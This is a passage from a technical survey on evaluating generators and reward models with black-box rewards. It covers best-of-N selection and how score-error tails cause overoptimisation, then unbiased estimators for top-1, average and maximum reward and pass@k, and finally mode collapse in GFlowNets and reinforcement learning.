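| N | Half the weight lies above | Weight on the top 1% of scores |
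|---|---|---|
| 1 | the 50th percentile | 1% |
| 8 | the 91.7th percentile | 8% |
| 64 | the 98.9th percentile | 47% |
| 512 | the 99.86th percentile | 99% |

A good result at N = 8 therefore doesn't imply a good result at N = 512, because the two depend on almost entirely different outputs. The table also shows how a model can have high ranking accuracy and still choose poor outputs. Only about 2% of random pairs include an output from the top 1% of scores, so even serious errors on those outputs barely lower the accuracy. At N = 64, however, the same outputs have almost half the weight.

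The effect of one more sample has a similar formula. After N draws, another draw changes the choice only if it beats the current winner, and the reward then changes by the difference in Q between the two. Adding up these changes gives

V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u)

Here u^N is the probability that the first N draws all fall below u, and 1 − u is the probability that the new draw falls above it. Their product is largest at u = N/(N + 1), so the effect of a 65th sample depends mainly on whether Q rises or falls around the 98.5th percentile. If Q never falls, more samples never lower the expected top-1 reward.

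Gui and colleagues also prove that V(N) can't change direction more often than Q does. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(N) has at most one peak too, so it is safe to stop at the first N where another sample doesn't help. In general, V(N) can have more than one turning point, which contradicts a stronger theorem stated by Khalaf and colleagues, that it has at most one for any bounded true reward. Suppose the reward is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles and above the 99th, and 0 elsewhere. The identity then gives an expected top-1 reward of 0.41 at N = 1, 0.63 at N = 3, 0.29 at N = 25 and 0.87 at N = 200. Someone who stopped at N = 3 would miss the later, larger rise.

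### Estimating every N from one pool

An evaluator doesn't know Q exactly, but one pool of M outputs with known rewards is enough to estimate V(N) for every N up to M. The appendix of *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a language model that answers questions with the help of a web browser, gives the formula. Let r₍₁₎, r₍₂₎, …, r₍M₎ be the rewards in order of model score, from lowest to highest, and let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b things from a. Then

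estimate of V(N) = Σ C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N) × r₍ⱼ₎, summed from j = N to M

The formula averages over every possible group of N outputs from the pool. The output in position j has the highest score in a group if the other N − 1 members all come from the j − 1 outputs below it, which happens in C(j − 1, N − 1) groups. The six-candidate pool has 20 groups of three. The output with the highest score overall ranks first in 10 of them, and the next three rank first in 6, 3 and 1, so the estimate for N = 3 is (10 × 5 + 6 × 6 + 3 × 8 + 1 × 3)/20 = 5.65.

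| N | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected top-1 reward | 4 | 5.4 | 5.65 | 5.47 | 5.17 | 5 |
| Expected reward of a perfect choice | 4 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 7.27 | 7.67 | 8 |
| Normalised top-1 reward | undefined | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

The same model looks quite good at N = 2 and poor at N = 6. Its expected top-1 reward is highest at N = 3, because a larger group is more likely to include the output the model wrongly ranks first. The normalised value falls from the start, because the reward of the best available output rises faster with N than the reward of the output the model chooses.

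This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many pools, but it is noisy when N is close to M because it then depends on very few outputs, with only one per input at N = M. When scores are tied, Gui and colleagues give each tied output the average reward of its group, which has the same effect as breaking ties at random.

*WebGPT* used the formula to predict how people would rate the chosen answers, with a second reward model, trained on separate data, in place of the black box. The predictions agreed well with human preferences up to N = 64. The researchers expected the predictions to be too optimistic for much larger N, because the chosen answers would eventually exploit the second model's errors as well.

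No pool can show what happens far beyond its own size. Suppose two reward curves are identical except in the top fraction δ of scores, and that all rewards lie between r_min and r_max. Gui and colleagues prove that the expected top-1 rewards then differ by at most

(r_max − r_min) × (1 − (1 − δ)^N)

which is never more than (r_max − r_min) × Nδ. For rewards between 0 and 1, a fault in the top 0.1% of scores can change the result by at most 0.03 at N = 32, but by up to 0.63 at N = 1,000. A team that tests its model at N = 32 and then uses it at N = 1,000 has almost no evidence about the outputs that it will actually select.

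### Why the distribution of score errors matters

Whether Q falls at the top depends on the kinds of errors the model makes. Suppose the model score is the true reward plus an error. A very high score could then mean that the output is very good or that the error is very large. Best-of-N selection with a large N returns outputs with extreme scores, so it works only as long as high reward remains the more likely explanation.

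In the simplest case, correct outputs have a reward of 1, incorrect outputs have a reward of 0, and half of the outputs are correct. Let p be the probability density of the error. An output with score s has an error of s − 1 if it is correct and s if it is incorrect, so the odds that it is correct are p(s − 1)/p(s). The table shows the resulting probabilities for a Gaussian (normal) error, a Laplace error (exponential tails) and a Student-t error with 3 degrees of freedom (heavy tails), each with a scale of 1.

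| Score | Gaussian error | Laplace error | Student-t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 73% | 66% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 73% | 55% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

With Gaussian errors, each extra unit of error reduces the probability by a larger factor than the one before. A correct output needs less error than an incorrect one to reach the same high score, so the higher the score, the more likely the output is to be correct. Best-of-N therefore keeps improving as N grows, but slowly, because the highest score among N samples grows only with the square root of log N.

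Each additional unit of size makes Laplace errors about 2.7 times rarer in this example. Above a score of 1, a higher score is no further evidence that the output is correct, so best-of-N levels off at 73%.

Heavy-tailed errors become rarer so slowly that an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99. An extreme score is therefore almost as likely for an incorrect output as for a correct one, and the chance that the output is correct returns to the pool mean of 50%. Moderately high scores are still informative, so selection helps at first. Gui and colleagues calculate that the best N for this example is 11.

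The same pattern holds for rewards with more than two values. As N grows, the expected top-1 reward approaches the highest possible reward if the errors are Gaussian, a level between the mean and the highest reward if they are Laplace, and the mean if they are heavy-tailed. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that outputs with rewards close to the highest occur, and that the errors have the same distribution whatever the true reward.

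Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso had earlier proved a similar result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) for outputs whose score exceeds a rising threshold. If the errors are independent of the true reward and have sufficiently heavy tails, the expected reward returns to its overall mean. If the tails are light enough and the true reward has no upper limit, the expected reward rises without limit. They also found that Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model for chat, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed but doesn't prove it, because a score combines reward and error, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the two are probably not independent in practice.

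That last assumption matters a great deal. Suppose the errors are Gaussian, but with a standard deviation of 1 for correct outputs and 2 for incorrect ones. The odds that an output is correct are 2 to 1 at a score of 2, slightly worse than even at 3, and about 1 to 1,500 at 6. Correct outputs have higher scores on average, but nearly all the extreme scores belong to incorrect ones. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if the errors are Gaussian and their size depends on the reward, the expected top-1 reward approaches the reward level at which the errors vary most as N grows. If that level is below the pool mean, a large enough N is worse than choosing at random.

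Such effects may explain the falling curves that Gao and colleagues measured. They point out that independent Gaussian noise added to a normally distributed reward makes the top-1 reward lower than the model score predicts, but never makes it fall as the score rises. The fall must therefore come from a different kind of noise or another fault in the learned model.

### Tests on simulated and real reward models

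Gui and colleagues first simulated scores with known errors, for values of N up to 512. Gaussian errors never produced a fall, and Laplace errors produced only plateaus. Student-t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom produced a fall every time, even when the correlation between score and reward was 0.95. With the heaviest tails, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 delayed the fall and made it smaller, moving the best N from 12 to 32 and reducing the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of the reward. Student-t errors with 30 degrees of freedom produced no fall up to N = 512, although the theory predicts one at some larger N.

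Real reward models did better than the heavy-tailed simulations. In one experiment, a language model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems and 1,319 school-level ones, and four reward models ranked them. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, none of them showed a statistically clear fall. When one of them, Tulu-3 8B, saw only the answer, its results on the competition problems peaked at N = 4 and fell by 6 percentage points by N = 256. This fall was no longer statistically clear when a placeholder replaced the question in the usual chat format, so the unfamiliar format may have contributed to the fall along with the missing question.

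The broader test reused pools of 32 responses per prompt from PPE, a benchmark built by Frick and colleagues. Gui and colleagues paired 13 learned reward models with five tasks, for a total of 65 combinations. For each combination, they compared the four highest-scoring responses, the top eighth, with the whole pool. In 59 combinations, the top eighth contained a larger share of correct responses than the whole pool. The other six were all on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems.

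| Reward model on MBPP+ | Ranking accuracy | Top eighth minus pool mean | Best N | Loss from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.537 | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.514 | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| Starling-7B | 0.387 | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.464 | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.452 | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.477 | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |

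Eurus-RM-7B is the only model whose share of correct programs shows a statistically clear rise and fall. The share peaks at N = 2 and is 0.059 lower at N = 32 (95% interval 0.018 to 0.100). The four models whose best N is 1 do worse than a random choice even with only two programs to choose between. One of them is Starling-7B, whose scores on chat responses looked normally distributed to Kwa and colleagues. The distribution of a model's scores on one kind of text is evidently a poor guide to how well it chooses on another.

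The incorrect programs near the top of these rankings tended to look well made. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs, and slightly more likely to be valid Python and to define the required function. The top eighth chosen by Eurus-RM-7B was 13 percentage points better than the pool when Llama-3-8B wrote the programs, but 13 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku did. A safe N for one generator may therefore be unsafe for another, even with the same reward model and problems.

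Gui and colleagues then tested whether the top-eighth statistic could predict when limiting N would improve the results. They split each combination's prompts into two halves, chose an upper limit on N using one half and measured its effect on the other. Using each half in turn gave 130 cases, and the limit clearly improved the results in nine of them. They scored each statistic by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen case from these nine as riskier than a randomly chosen case from the rest. The top-eighth statistic had an AUC of 0.983 and ordinary ranking accuracy had 0.972, a difference too small to rule out chance. The spread of the highest scores, which requires no black-box rewards, had an AUC of only 0.355, worse than guessing.

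Ranking accuracy seems to have done so well because these models ordered programs poorly throughout the list, not only at the top. It is close to 0.5 or below in all six combinations in the table. In this benchmark, the simpler measure would have caught nearly all the same problems, but it can miss them elsewhere. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, where errors were larger for worse outputs, the top-1 reward fell as N grew even though ranking accuracy was 0.828. The benchmark has only nine risky cases, eight of them in programming, which is too few to show how often real models have both high ranking accuracy and a falling top-1 reward.

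Theory also gives ranking accuracy some support. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a model that orders every output correctly is optimal for best-of-N at any N. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) studies imperfect models using the win rate, the probability that the chosen output is better than another random output from the same generator. It shows that best-of-N achieves a nearly optimal win rate if the model orders most random pairs correctly and N has been tuned, although too large an N can still do harm.

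Their guarantee doesn't cover the top-1 reward. Suppose 1% of a generator's outputs are worth 1,000 points each and the rest are worth between 0 and 1. A model that ranks the valuable outputs last but orders everything else correctly gets only about 2% of random pairs wrong. With N = 64, the output it chooses beats a random one about 97% of the time, but its top-1 reward is below 1, while a random choice would average more than 10.

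## Average reward: the quality of the whole list

Average reward is the mean black-box reward of the top-k list. It is the right measure when someone will use every output in the list, as when a laboratory synthesises all ten molecules a model proposes or an editor reads all five suggested headlines. It equals the expected reward of an output picked at random from the list, and multiplying it by k gives the total reward of the batch.

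The order of the list doesn't affect the average reward, because a sum is the same in any order. The earlier list with rewards 3, 5, 1, 2 and −1 has an average of 2. Reversing it leaves the average at 2 but lowers the top-1 reward from 3 to −1 and the rank correlation from 0.8 to −0.8.

### Shared pools and separate searches

On a fixed pool, average reward tests whether the model's top k outputs are the k with the highest rewards. The six-candidate pool used for top-1 reward had rewards of 5, 6, 8, 3, 2 and 0 in model order. For k = 3 the average is 19/3 = 6.33, the highest possible for three candidates, even though the model's normalised top-1 reward was only 0.25. For k = 6, every model selects the whole pool and averages 4, so the test is informative only if k is well below the size of the pool.

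When each model searches for its own outputs, as in the GROOT experiments, the average reward mostly measures how good the generator is. A generator that finds outputs with rewards of 7, 8 and 9 averages 8 even if it ranks them exactly backwards, while one that finds outputs with rewards of 3, 2 and 1 averages 2 even if it ranks them perfectly.

Results from molecular design show that choosing outputs is hard to separate from generating them. *TRACE* (2026) describes a search method that widens or narrows the region it explores based on its recent success. Adjusting the region this way improved results on both objectives tested when the method's own generator proposed the molecules, but not when a genetic algorithm did.

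### The choice of k

Changing k can change which of two models has the higher average reward. Suppose both models rank the same eight candidates, whose rewards are 10, 8, 6, 6, 5, 1, 1 and 0.

| k | Model A's kth output | Model A's average | Model B's kth output | Model B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 6.33 | 8 | 6.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 6.25 |
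| 5 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 7 |

A laboratory that can test two candidates should use model A, and one that can test five should use model B. The evaluator should therefore set k to the number of outputs that people will use. If that number is uncertain, the evaluator can report the average for every k up to 10, which requires no more black-box evaluations than reporting it for k = 10 alone.

Papers on molecular design often report a similar average, but they usually choose the k outputs with the highest true reward, rather than the highest model score, from everything the generator has produced. This average never rises as k grows. It also never falls as the generator produces more outputs, so a comparison is fair only if every method has had the same number of evaluations. *Oracle-Budgeted Molecular Optimization with Short-Term Graph Memory* (2026), for example, uses k = 10 and reports that one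 generator's average was 0.542 after 1,000 evaluations and 0.648 after 10,000.

*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) reports such averages for three values of k. The paper introduces generative flow networks, which are trained to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward, and compares one with MARS, a method based on random sampling, and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. After a million samples, MARS had a higher average than PPO for k = 10 (8.31 to 8.25) but a lower one for k = 100 (8.03 to 8.08) and k = 1,000 (7.64 to 7.82). These gaps are similar to or smaller than the spread between runs, so the reversal may be due to chance. The flow network had the highest average at every k.

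### The scale of the reward

Because an average depends on the size of each reward, one very bad output can outweigh several good ones. Under GROOT's tagging reward, which runs from −8 to 5, a list of four perfect outputs and one with only wrong tags averages (4 × 5 − 8)/5 = 2.4. Suppose another list has five outputs for a text with five parts to tag, and each output gets four parts right and one wrong. Each earns 4 × (4 − 2)/5 + 4/5 = 2.4, so this list also averages 2.4, even though none of its outputs is perfect. If the reward stopped at 0 instead of −8, the first list would average 4 and the second would still average 2.4. It helps to report the share of unacceptable outputs beside the average.

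Changing the reward scale can also change which model has the higher average, even if the outputs stay in the same order. Bengio and colleagues trained their flow network on (R/8)¹⁰ instead of R, to make it favour the best molecules more strongly. Suppose one list has raw rewards of 8 and 4, and another has 7 and 7. The raw averages are 6 and 7, so the second list is better. On the training scale the averages are 0.50 and 0.26, so the first is better. Neither answer is wrong, so the evaluator has to decide which scale reflects how much the outputs are worth to the people who use them. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes which list has the higher average.

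Differences in average reward look especially large when the reward is a product of many factors. In *Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives*, Chen, Drapeau and colleagues (2026) trained flow networks to assemble sets of elements. Each element contributed one factor, and the reward was the product of these factors. With one training objective, their modification raised the average reward of the best 1,000 distinct sets from 11,754 to 683,702, 58 times as high. For a set of 20 elements, raising every factor by 22.5% would produce that ratio.

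### Duplicates and near-duplicates

A list of five almost identical molecules, each with a reward of 9, has a higher average reward than a list of five different molecules with rewards of 9, 8, 8, 7 and 7, which averages 7.8. But the second list gives a chemist five ideas instead of one.

Removing exact copies solves only part of this problem, because a molecule with one atom changed still counts as new. Bengio and colleagues, who counted each written formula once, therefore also reported the mean Tanimoto similarity between pairs in the top 1,000. Tanimoto similarity measures how much two molecules' structural features overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean was 0.44 for the flow network, 0.59 for MARS and 0.62 for PPO. Low similarity alone isn't a sign of quality, since a generator that acted at random scored 0.231 and had very poor rewards.

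Another remedy is to count distinct outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold, which researchers often call modes. The count depends heavily on how "distinct" is defined. Bengio and colleagues found over 500 modes for the flow network when they required a reward above 7 and a similarity below 0.7 to every mode already found. They found more than 1,500 when they counted different molecular scaffolds (the core ring structures) with a reward above 8, despite the higher threshold. MARS had fewer than 100 under either definition.

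Such a count can move in the opposite direction to the average. Chen, Drapeau and colleagues report both for molecules, averaging reward over the top 1,000 distinct samples. With one of their five training objectives, the modification raised the number of modes from 9 to 25 but lowered the average from 6.69 to 6.47. A team that wanted varied starting points for drug design would probably accept that 3% fall, but it would have rejected the modification if it had looked only at average reward.

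### When a high mean reward hides collapse

Duplicates are a mild form of a more general failure called collapse, in which a generator produces only one kind of output and ignores others that are equally good. Flow networks make collapse easy to study because they have an explicit target. If Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible outputs, the target probability of output x is R(x)/Z. A generator that matches the target exactly has an expected reward of

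Σ R(x)² / Z

Suppose four possible outputs have rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1. The target probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the target's expected reward is (16 + 9 + 4 + 1)/10 = 3. A generator that always produces the first output has a higher mean reward, 4, although it never produces the other three.

In *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments*, Morozov, Maksimov and colleagues (2025) make this objection to an earlier study that treated a higher mean reward as better. They instead report how far the mean deviates from the target's expected reward, a comparison from *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* by Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023). Shen and colleagues proposed it mainly to detect the opposite fault, producing low-reward outputs too often. On one DNA-binding task, a standard flow network's mean reward levelled off at 78% of the target's. On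 another, it reached only 98% even after the network had drawn over 12 times as many samples as there were possible outputs.

Because they were concerned with means that are too low, some later papers cap the ratio at 100%. *Local Search GFlowNets* (2023) defines accuracy as

100 × min(mean reward / target's expected reward, 1)

In the four-output example, the collapsed generator's ratio is 4/3, so its accuracy is capped at 100%. The cap can also hide differences in what methods explore. In a task to design molecules that bind to a protein, a standard flow network and one trained with local search both had an accuracy of 100%, but the standard network found 706 modes during training and the one with local search found 5,228.

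An experiment in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of the cap on a collapsed generator. The task is to move to a point in a square, and the reward has four equally high peaks in the square. The experiment compares a flow network with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises mean reward, and with DARS-GRPO, the paper's variant of GRPO, which lowers the reward of outputs that resemble many others in the same batch. The ratios below use a target expected reward of about 3.54, calculated from the stated width of the peaks, assuming they barely overlap.

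| Measure | Flow network | GRPO | DARS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 3.44 | 6.96 | 4.59 |
| Ratio to the target's expected reward | 97% | 197% | 130% |
| Ratio capped at 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of samples at the least visited peak (target 25%) | 18.7% | 0% | 23.6% |

GRPO put all its samples at one peak, yet it had the highest mean reward and a perfect capped score. The uncapped ratio exposes this problem, but it doesn't rank the other two methods by how evenly they cover the peaks. DARS-GRPO divided its samples more evenly, but its mean reward was further from the target's expected reward, probably because its samples lay closer to the centre of each peak, where the reward is highest.

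Matching the target's expected reward doesn't rule out collapse either. In the four-output example, a generator that always produces the output worth 3 has the right mean. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the mean can match while every probability is wrong. *GFlowNet Training by Policy Gradients* (2024) therefore reports the capped ratio beside measures that compare the whole distribution, including total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. For the collapsed generator, total variation is (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.7, where 0 would be a perfect match.

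With a black-box reward, the target's expected reward is usually unknown, because calculating it directly requires the reward of every possible output. Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which they could list all the outputs. Morozov and colleagues could calculate it for the roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements of 20 items only because their reward had a simple formula. Otherwise, an evaluator can draw outputs uniformly at random and divide the mean of their squared rewards by their mean reward. This estimate is poor if high rewards are so rare that the sample misses them.

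### When collapse is harmless

Training to maximise mean reward tends to cause collapse even when several outputs are equally good. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an idealised generator with a separate adjustable parameter for each output. If output i has probability pᵢ, and aᵢ is its reward minus the generator's current mean reward, then during training

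rate of change of ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Suppose outputs A and B both have a reward of 1 and have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and output C has a reward of 0 and a probability of 0.2. The mean reward is 0.8, so a is 0.2 for both A and B. The right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04, so A becomes more probable relative to B although their rewards are equal. To correct this, Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the output's frequency in the current batch. On a set of causal reasoning problems with many valid answers, a language model trained this way found 44% of the valid answers, compared with 16% without the change.

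Collapse is harmless if the application needs only one output and the reward captures everything that matters about it. For example, a shop query has one correct set of tags, so a generator can always return that set without any loss. Shekhawat and colleagues also consider it desirable to concentrate on the best outcomes in conventional control problems. In these cases, the target's expected reward is the wrong standard because it would penalise a generator for always giving the best answer.

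Collapse is harmful when people want several different answers, or when the reward imperfectly predicts the result of a later test. Suppose a laboratory sends five molecules with equal rewards to a later trial, and each has a 40% chance of failing. If they are different enough to fail independently, the chance that all five fail is about 1%. If they are near-copies that pass or fail together, it is 40%. The average reward is the same in both cases, and so is the expected number of successes, three.

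A collapsed generator can also limit what researchers discover with a learned reward model in later rounds. Bengio and colleagues simulated this on a grid with 16 reward peaks. They scored each round's outputs with the true reward and used them to train the next learned model. The initial data covered four peaks. The flow network had found ten peaks within five rounds, while a random sampling method took up to ten rounds to find as many, and PPO had found eight by the end.

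## Maximum reward: the best output the list contains

The maximum reward is the highest black-box reward in the top-k list. It shows whether the list contains a good output, but not whether the model ranks it first. Like the average, it doesn't depend on the order of the list.

People can get the maximum reward only if they can query the black box for all k outputs and keep the best one. A laboratory can do this by assaying every protein in the list, and a programmer can do it by running the same tests on ten candidate programs. A chat assistant that has to reply immediately can't ask a person to rate five drafts first, and the shop in the GROOT example has no human annotation for new queries. Here the maximum is only an upper limit on what a better ranking of the same list could achieve. If a laboratory can test only three of ten outputs, the relevant figure is the maximum of the top three.

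### How the maximum grows with k

A longer list tends to have a higher maximum even if the model has no skill. Suppose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the list is a random draw. All k rewards fall below a level t with probability t^k, so the maximum exceeds t with probability 1 − t^k. Adding this up over all levels gives the expected maximum:

∫₀¹ (1 − t^k) dt = k/(k + 1)

The table also shows the expected maximum for normally distributed rewards, in standard deviations above the mean.

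| k | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rewards | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Normal rewards | 0 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

A fair comparison between models therefore needs the same k for each. A random list of the same length from the same pool is also a useful baseline. In the six-candidate pool with rewards 5, 6, 8, 3, 2 and 0 in model order, the top three have a maximum of 8, while three random candidates have an expected maximum of 6.7.

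The growth depends on the outputs being different. Five copies of one output have the same maximum as a single copy.

### Noisy measurements

If a laboratory measures k equally good proteins with normally distributed error, the highest reading is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true value when k = 5 and 2.51 when k = 100.

Real outputs usually differ in quality, so a high reading reflects both true quality and error. If true rewards and errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 100 readings is on average about 3.55 above the mean, and half of that, 1.77, is error.

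Measuring the winning output again and reporting only the new reading corrects the inflation. The new error had no influence on which output won, so it is zero on average. Averaging the two readings would keep half of the inflation.

Measuring every output several times also helps. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022), a widely used set of design tasks, averages 16 simulated trials for each robot body, which divides the standard deviation of independent errors by four. In another task, which tests a hopping robot's controller, it uses a single trial, so the maximum includes the full effect of any randomness in that trial.

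Repeated scoring can't correct an error built into the black box. Design-Bench scores new superconductors with a model fitted to laboratory data, because making each material would be too expensive. The model's rank correlation with held-out measurements is about 0.92, compared with 0.71 for the model that scores drug molecules. If such a model overrates a design, it will do so every time, and taking the maximum favours those overrated designs. Only a real experiment, or a second model with different errors, could reveal the error.

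### Estimating the best of k from a larger sample

An evaluator who has scored n random samples can estimate the expected maximum of k samples for every k up to n. Let r₍₁₎, …, r₍ₙ₎ be the rewards from lowest to highest. Then

estimate of best of k = Σ C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k) × r₍ᵢ₎, summed from i = k to n

This is the formula for expected top-1 reward, except that it orders the outputs by true reward instead of model score. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) proves that the estimate is unbiased. The highest reward in the sample has a weight of k/n, so with 128 samples and k = 64, half of the weight is on one output.

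When each output is simply right or wrong, the expected maximum is the probability that at least one of k samples is right, which researchers call pass@k. If c of the n samples are right, the formula becomes

estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the share of groups of k samples that contain no right answer. With 2 right answers among 10 samples, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 = 0.78.

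Estimating pass@k from the observed success rate, c/n, as 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives a value that is too low on average. Suppose half of a generator's programs are correct, so that the true pass@2 is 0.75, and an evaluator draws two. This estimate is 0, 0.75 or 1 for zero, one or two correct programs, which averages 0.625. The unbiased formula gives 0, 1 or 1, which averages 0.75. Walder and Karkhanis also prove that no unbiased estimator exists when n is smaller than k.

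Both formulas assume independent samples. Beam search outputs are not independent, so their maximum describes that particular list and is only weak evidence of what k random samples would contain.

### The gap between maximum and top-1 reward

The maximum reward minus the top-1 reward is the reward lost by not choosing the best output in the list. A person could gain that much by querying the black box for every output and picking the best, instead of trusting the model's first choice. But a smaller gap doesn't always mean the model chose better, because the gap can also shrink when the outputs get worse.

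| | Rewards in model order | Top-1 | Maximum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6, 4, 9, 5, 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| After training | 5, 4, 6, 5, 3 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

Training has cut the gap by two thirds, yet both the model's choice and the best available output are worse.

In Hashimoto and Raman's results on flight requests (ATIS), the gap between maximum and top-1 reward is 0.373 for the baseline, 0.337 for Shu++ and 0.459 for GROOT. Shu++ has the smallest gap even though both of its rewards are the lowest of the three, while GROOT has the highest rewards and the largest gap. In the "moorpark" example, the maximum is 5 before and after training, so the gap falls from 4.333 to 0.333 entirely because the first output improved. The gap is easy to interpret only when the maximum hasn't changed, so an evaluator should always report the top-1 and maximum rewards with it.

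Noise in the black-box reward also widens the gap between maximum and top-1 reward. The model ranks the outputs without using their black-box scores, so the error in the top-ranked output's score is zero on average, whereas the highest score in the list tends to have a positive error. With five equally good outputs, the gap would average 1.16 standard deviations of the error, even though no other choice would have been better.

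### Batches of proposed designs

Research on design optimisation, which aims to propose a better material, DNA sequence or robot body using only a fixed set of past measurements, relies heavily on the maximum reward. Trabucco and colleagues let each method propose 128 designs, scored all of them and reported the highest reward, averaged over eight runs. They scaled rewards so that 0 and 1 match the worst and best designs in a full dataset, part of which they withheld from the methods. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) also compares 25 methods by the best design each one found. In *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024) found that this maximum is more closely related to how well a model orders designs than to its squared error.

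Many papers also report the median of the 128 rewards, often in an appendix. *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports both the maximum and the median for 24 methods, including its own, SPADE. The two statistics can disagree completely. In the table, the Ant task is to design a four-legged robot, and the TF Bind 8 task is to find DNA sequences that bind strongly to a protein.

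| Task | Method | Maximum (rank) | Median (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | CMA-ES | 1.561 (1st) | −0.045 (24th) |
| Ant | SPADE | 0.978 (2nd) | 0.935 (1st) |
| TF Bind 8 | PGS | 0.981 (2nd) | 0.375 (24th) |
| TF Bind 8 | SPADE | 0.923 (joint 10th) | 0.679 (1st) |

CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method, proposes mostly useless robots and occasionally an excellent one. Its maximum also varies greatly between runs, with a standard error of 0.896, which is larger than its lead over SPADE. Yang and colleagues attribute the high average to outliers. SPADE is clearly the better choice for a team that could build only a few robots, but the data don't show which method is better for a team that could build all 128.

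The evaluator already has 128 rewards per run, so the best-of-k formula can give the values between these extremes without any new reward evaluations. These values would show how many designs, picked at random from the batch, a team would have to test before CMA-ES became the better choice.

Random designs would be another useful comparison. The full TF Bind 8 dataset covers every DNA sequence of eight letters, and Trabucco and colleagues gave the methods only the lower-scoring half. The best reward in that half, 0.439, is therefore close to the median of all sequences. A random sequence beats it about half the time, and the chance that 128 random sequences all fail to beat it is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. A maximum above 0.439 is therefore no evidence of skill, even though it beats everything in the training data, but a median above 0.439 is some evidence. Seven of the 24 methods have a median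 of 0.439 or lower, including BDI, whose maximum of 0.973 is joint fourth highest.

Medians can depend heavily on how researchers run a method. The method ICT, for example, has a median of 0.551 on TF Bind 8 in Yang and colleagues' results but 0.366 in *Training Diffusion Language Models for Black-Box Optimization* (2026).

### Training a generator for its best output

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the mean reward, but generators with the same mean can have very different maxima. Suppose every output of one generator has a reward of 0.5, while another generator's outputs have a reward of 1 one time in six and 0.4 otherwise. Both have a mean of 0.5. With five samples, the expected maximum is 0.5 for the first generator and 0.76 for the second.

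Walder and Karkhanis train the generator directly to maximize the best reward among k samples. On problems with right or wrong answers, their method also gives credit to a wrong answer, in proportion to the chance that k − 1 samples drawn at random from the others include a right one. With 16 samples and k = 8, a wrong answer gets 47% of the credit of a right one if there is one right answer, and 95% if there are four. Training therefore changes the generator little on problems it already solves in most groups of eight, and more on problems it rarely solves.

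Walder and Karkhanis tested this on mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. Training for k = 1 gave a pass@1 of 51.2% and a pass@16 of 56.8%. Training for k = 8 gave 48.6% and 61.9%. The second model is worse for someone who will use a single answer. If someone can check which answer is right, it is level or slightly ahead with two answers (52.1% against 51.8%) and clearly ahead with four (56.3% against 53.7%). Walder and Karkhanis also report that changing k gradually during training can improve the pass rate for both one answer and several. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) derives their training rule in a different way and extends it to outputs sampled from another policy.

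Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, avoid having to choose k. For rewards between 0 and 1, let p(t) be the probability that an output's reward exceeds t. The mean reward is ∫ p(t) dt. The maximum of k outputs stays at or below t only if all k do, so its expected value is

B(k) = ∫₀¹ [1 − (1 − p(t))^k] dt

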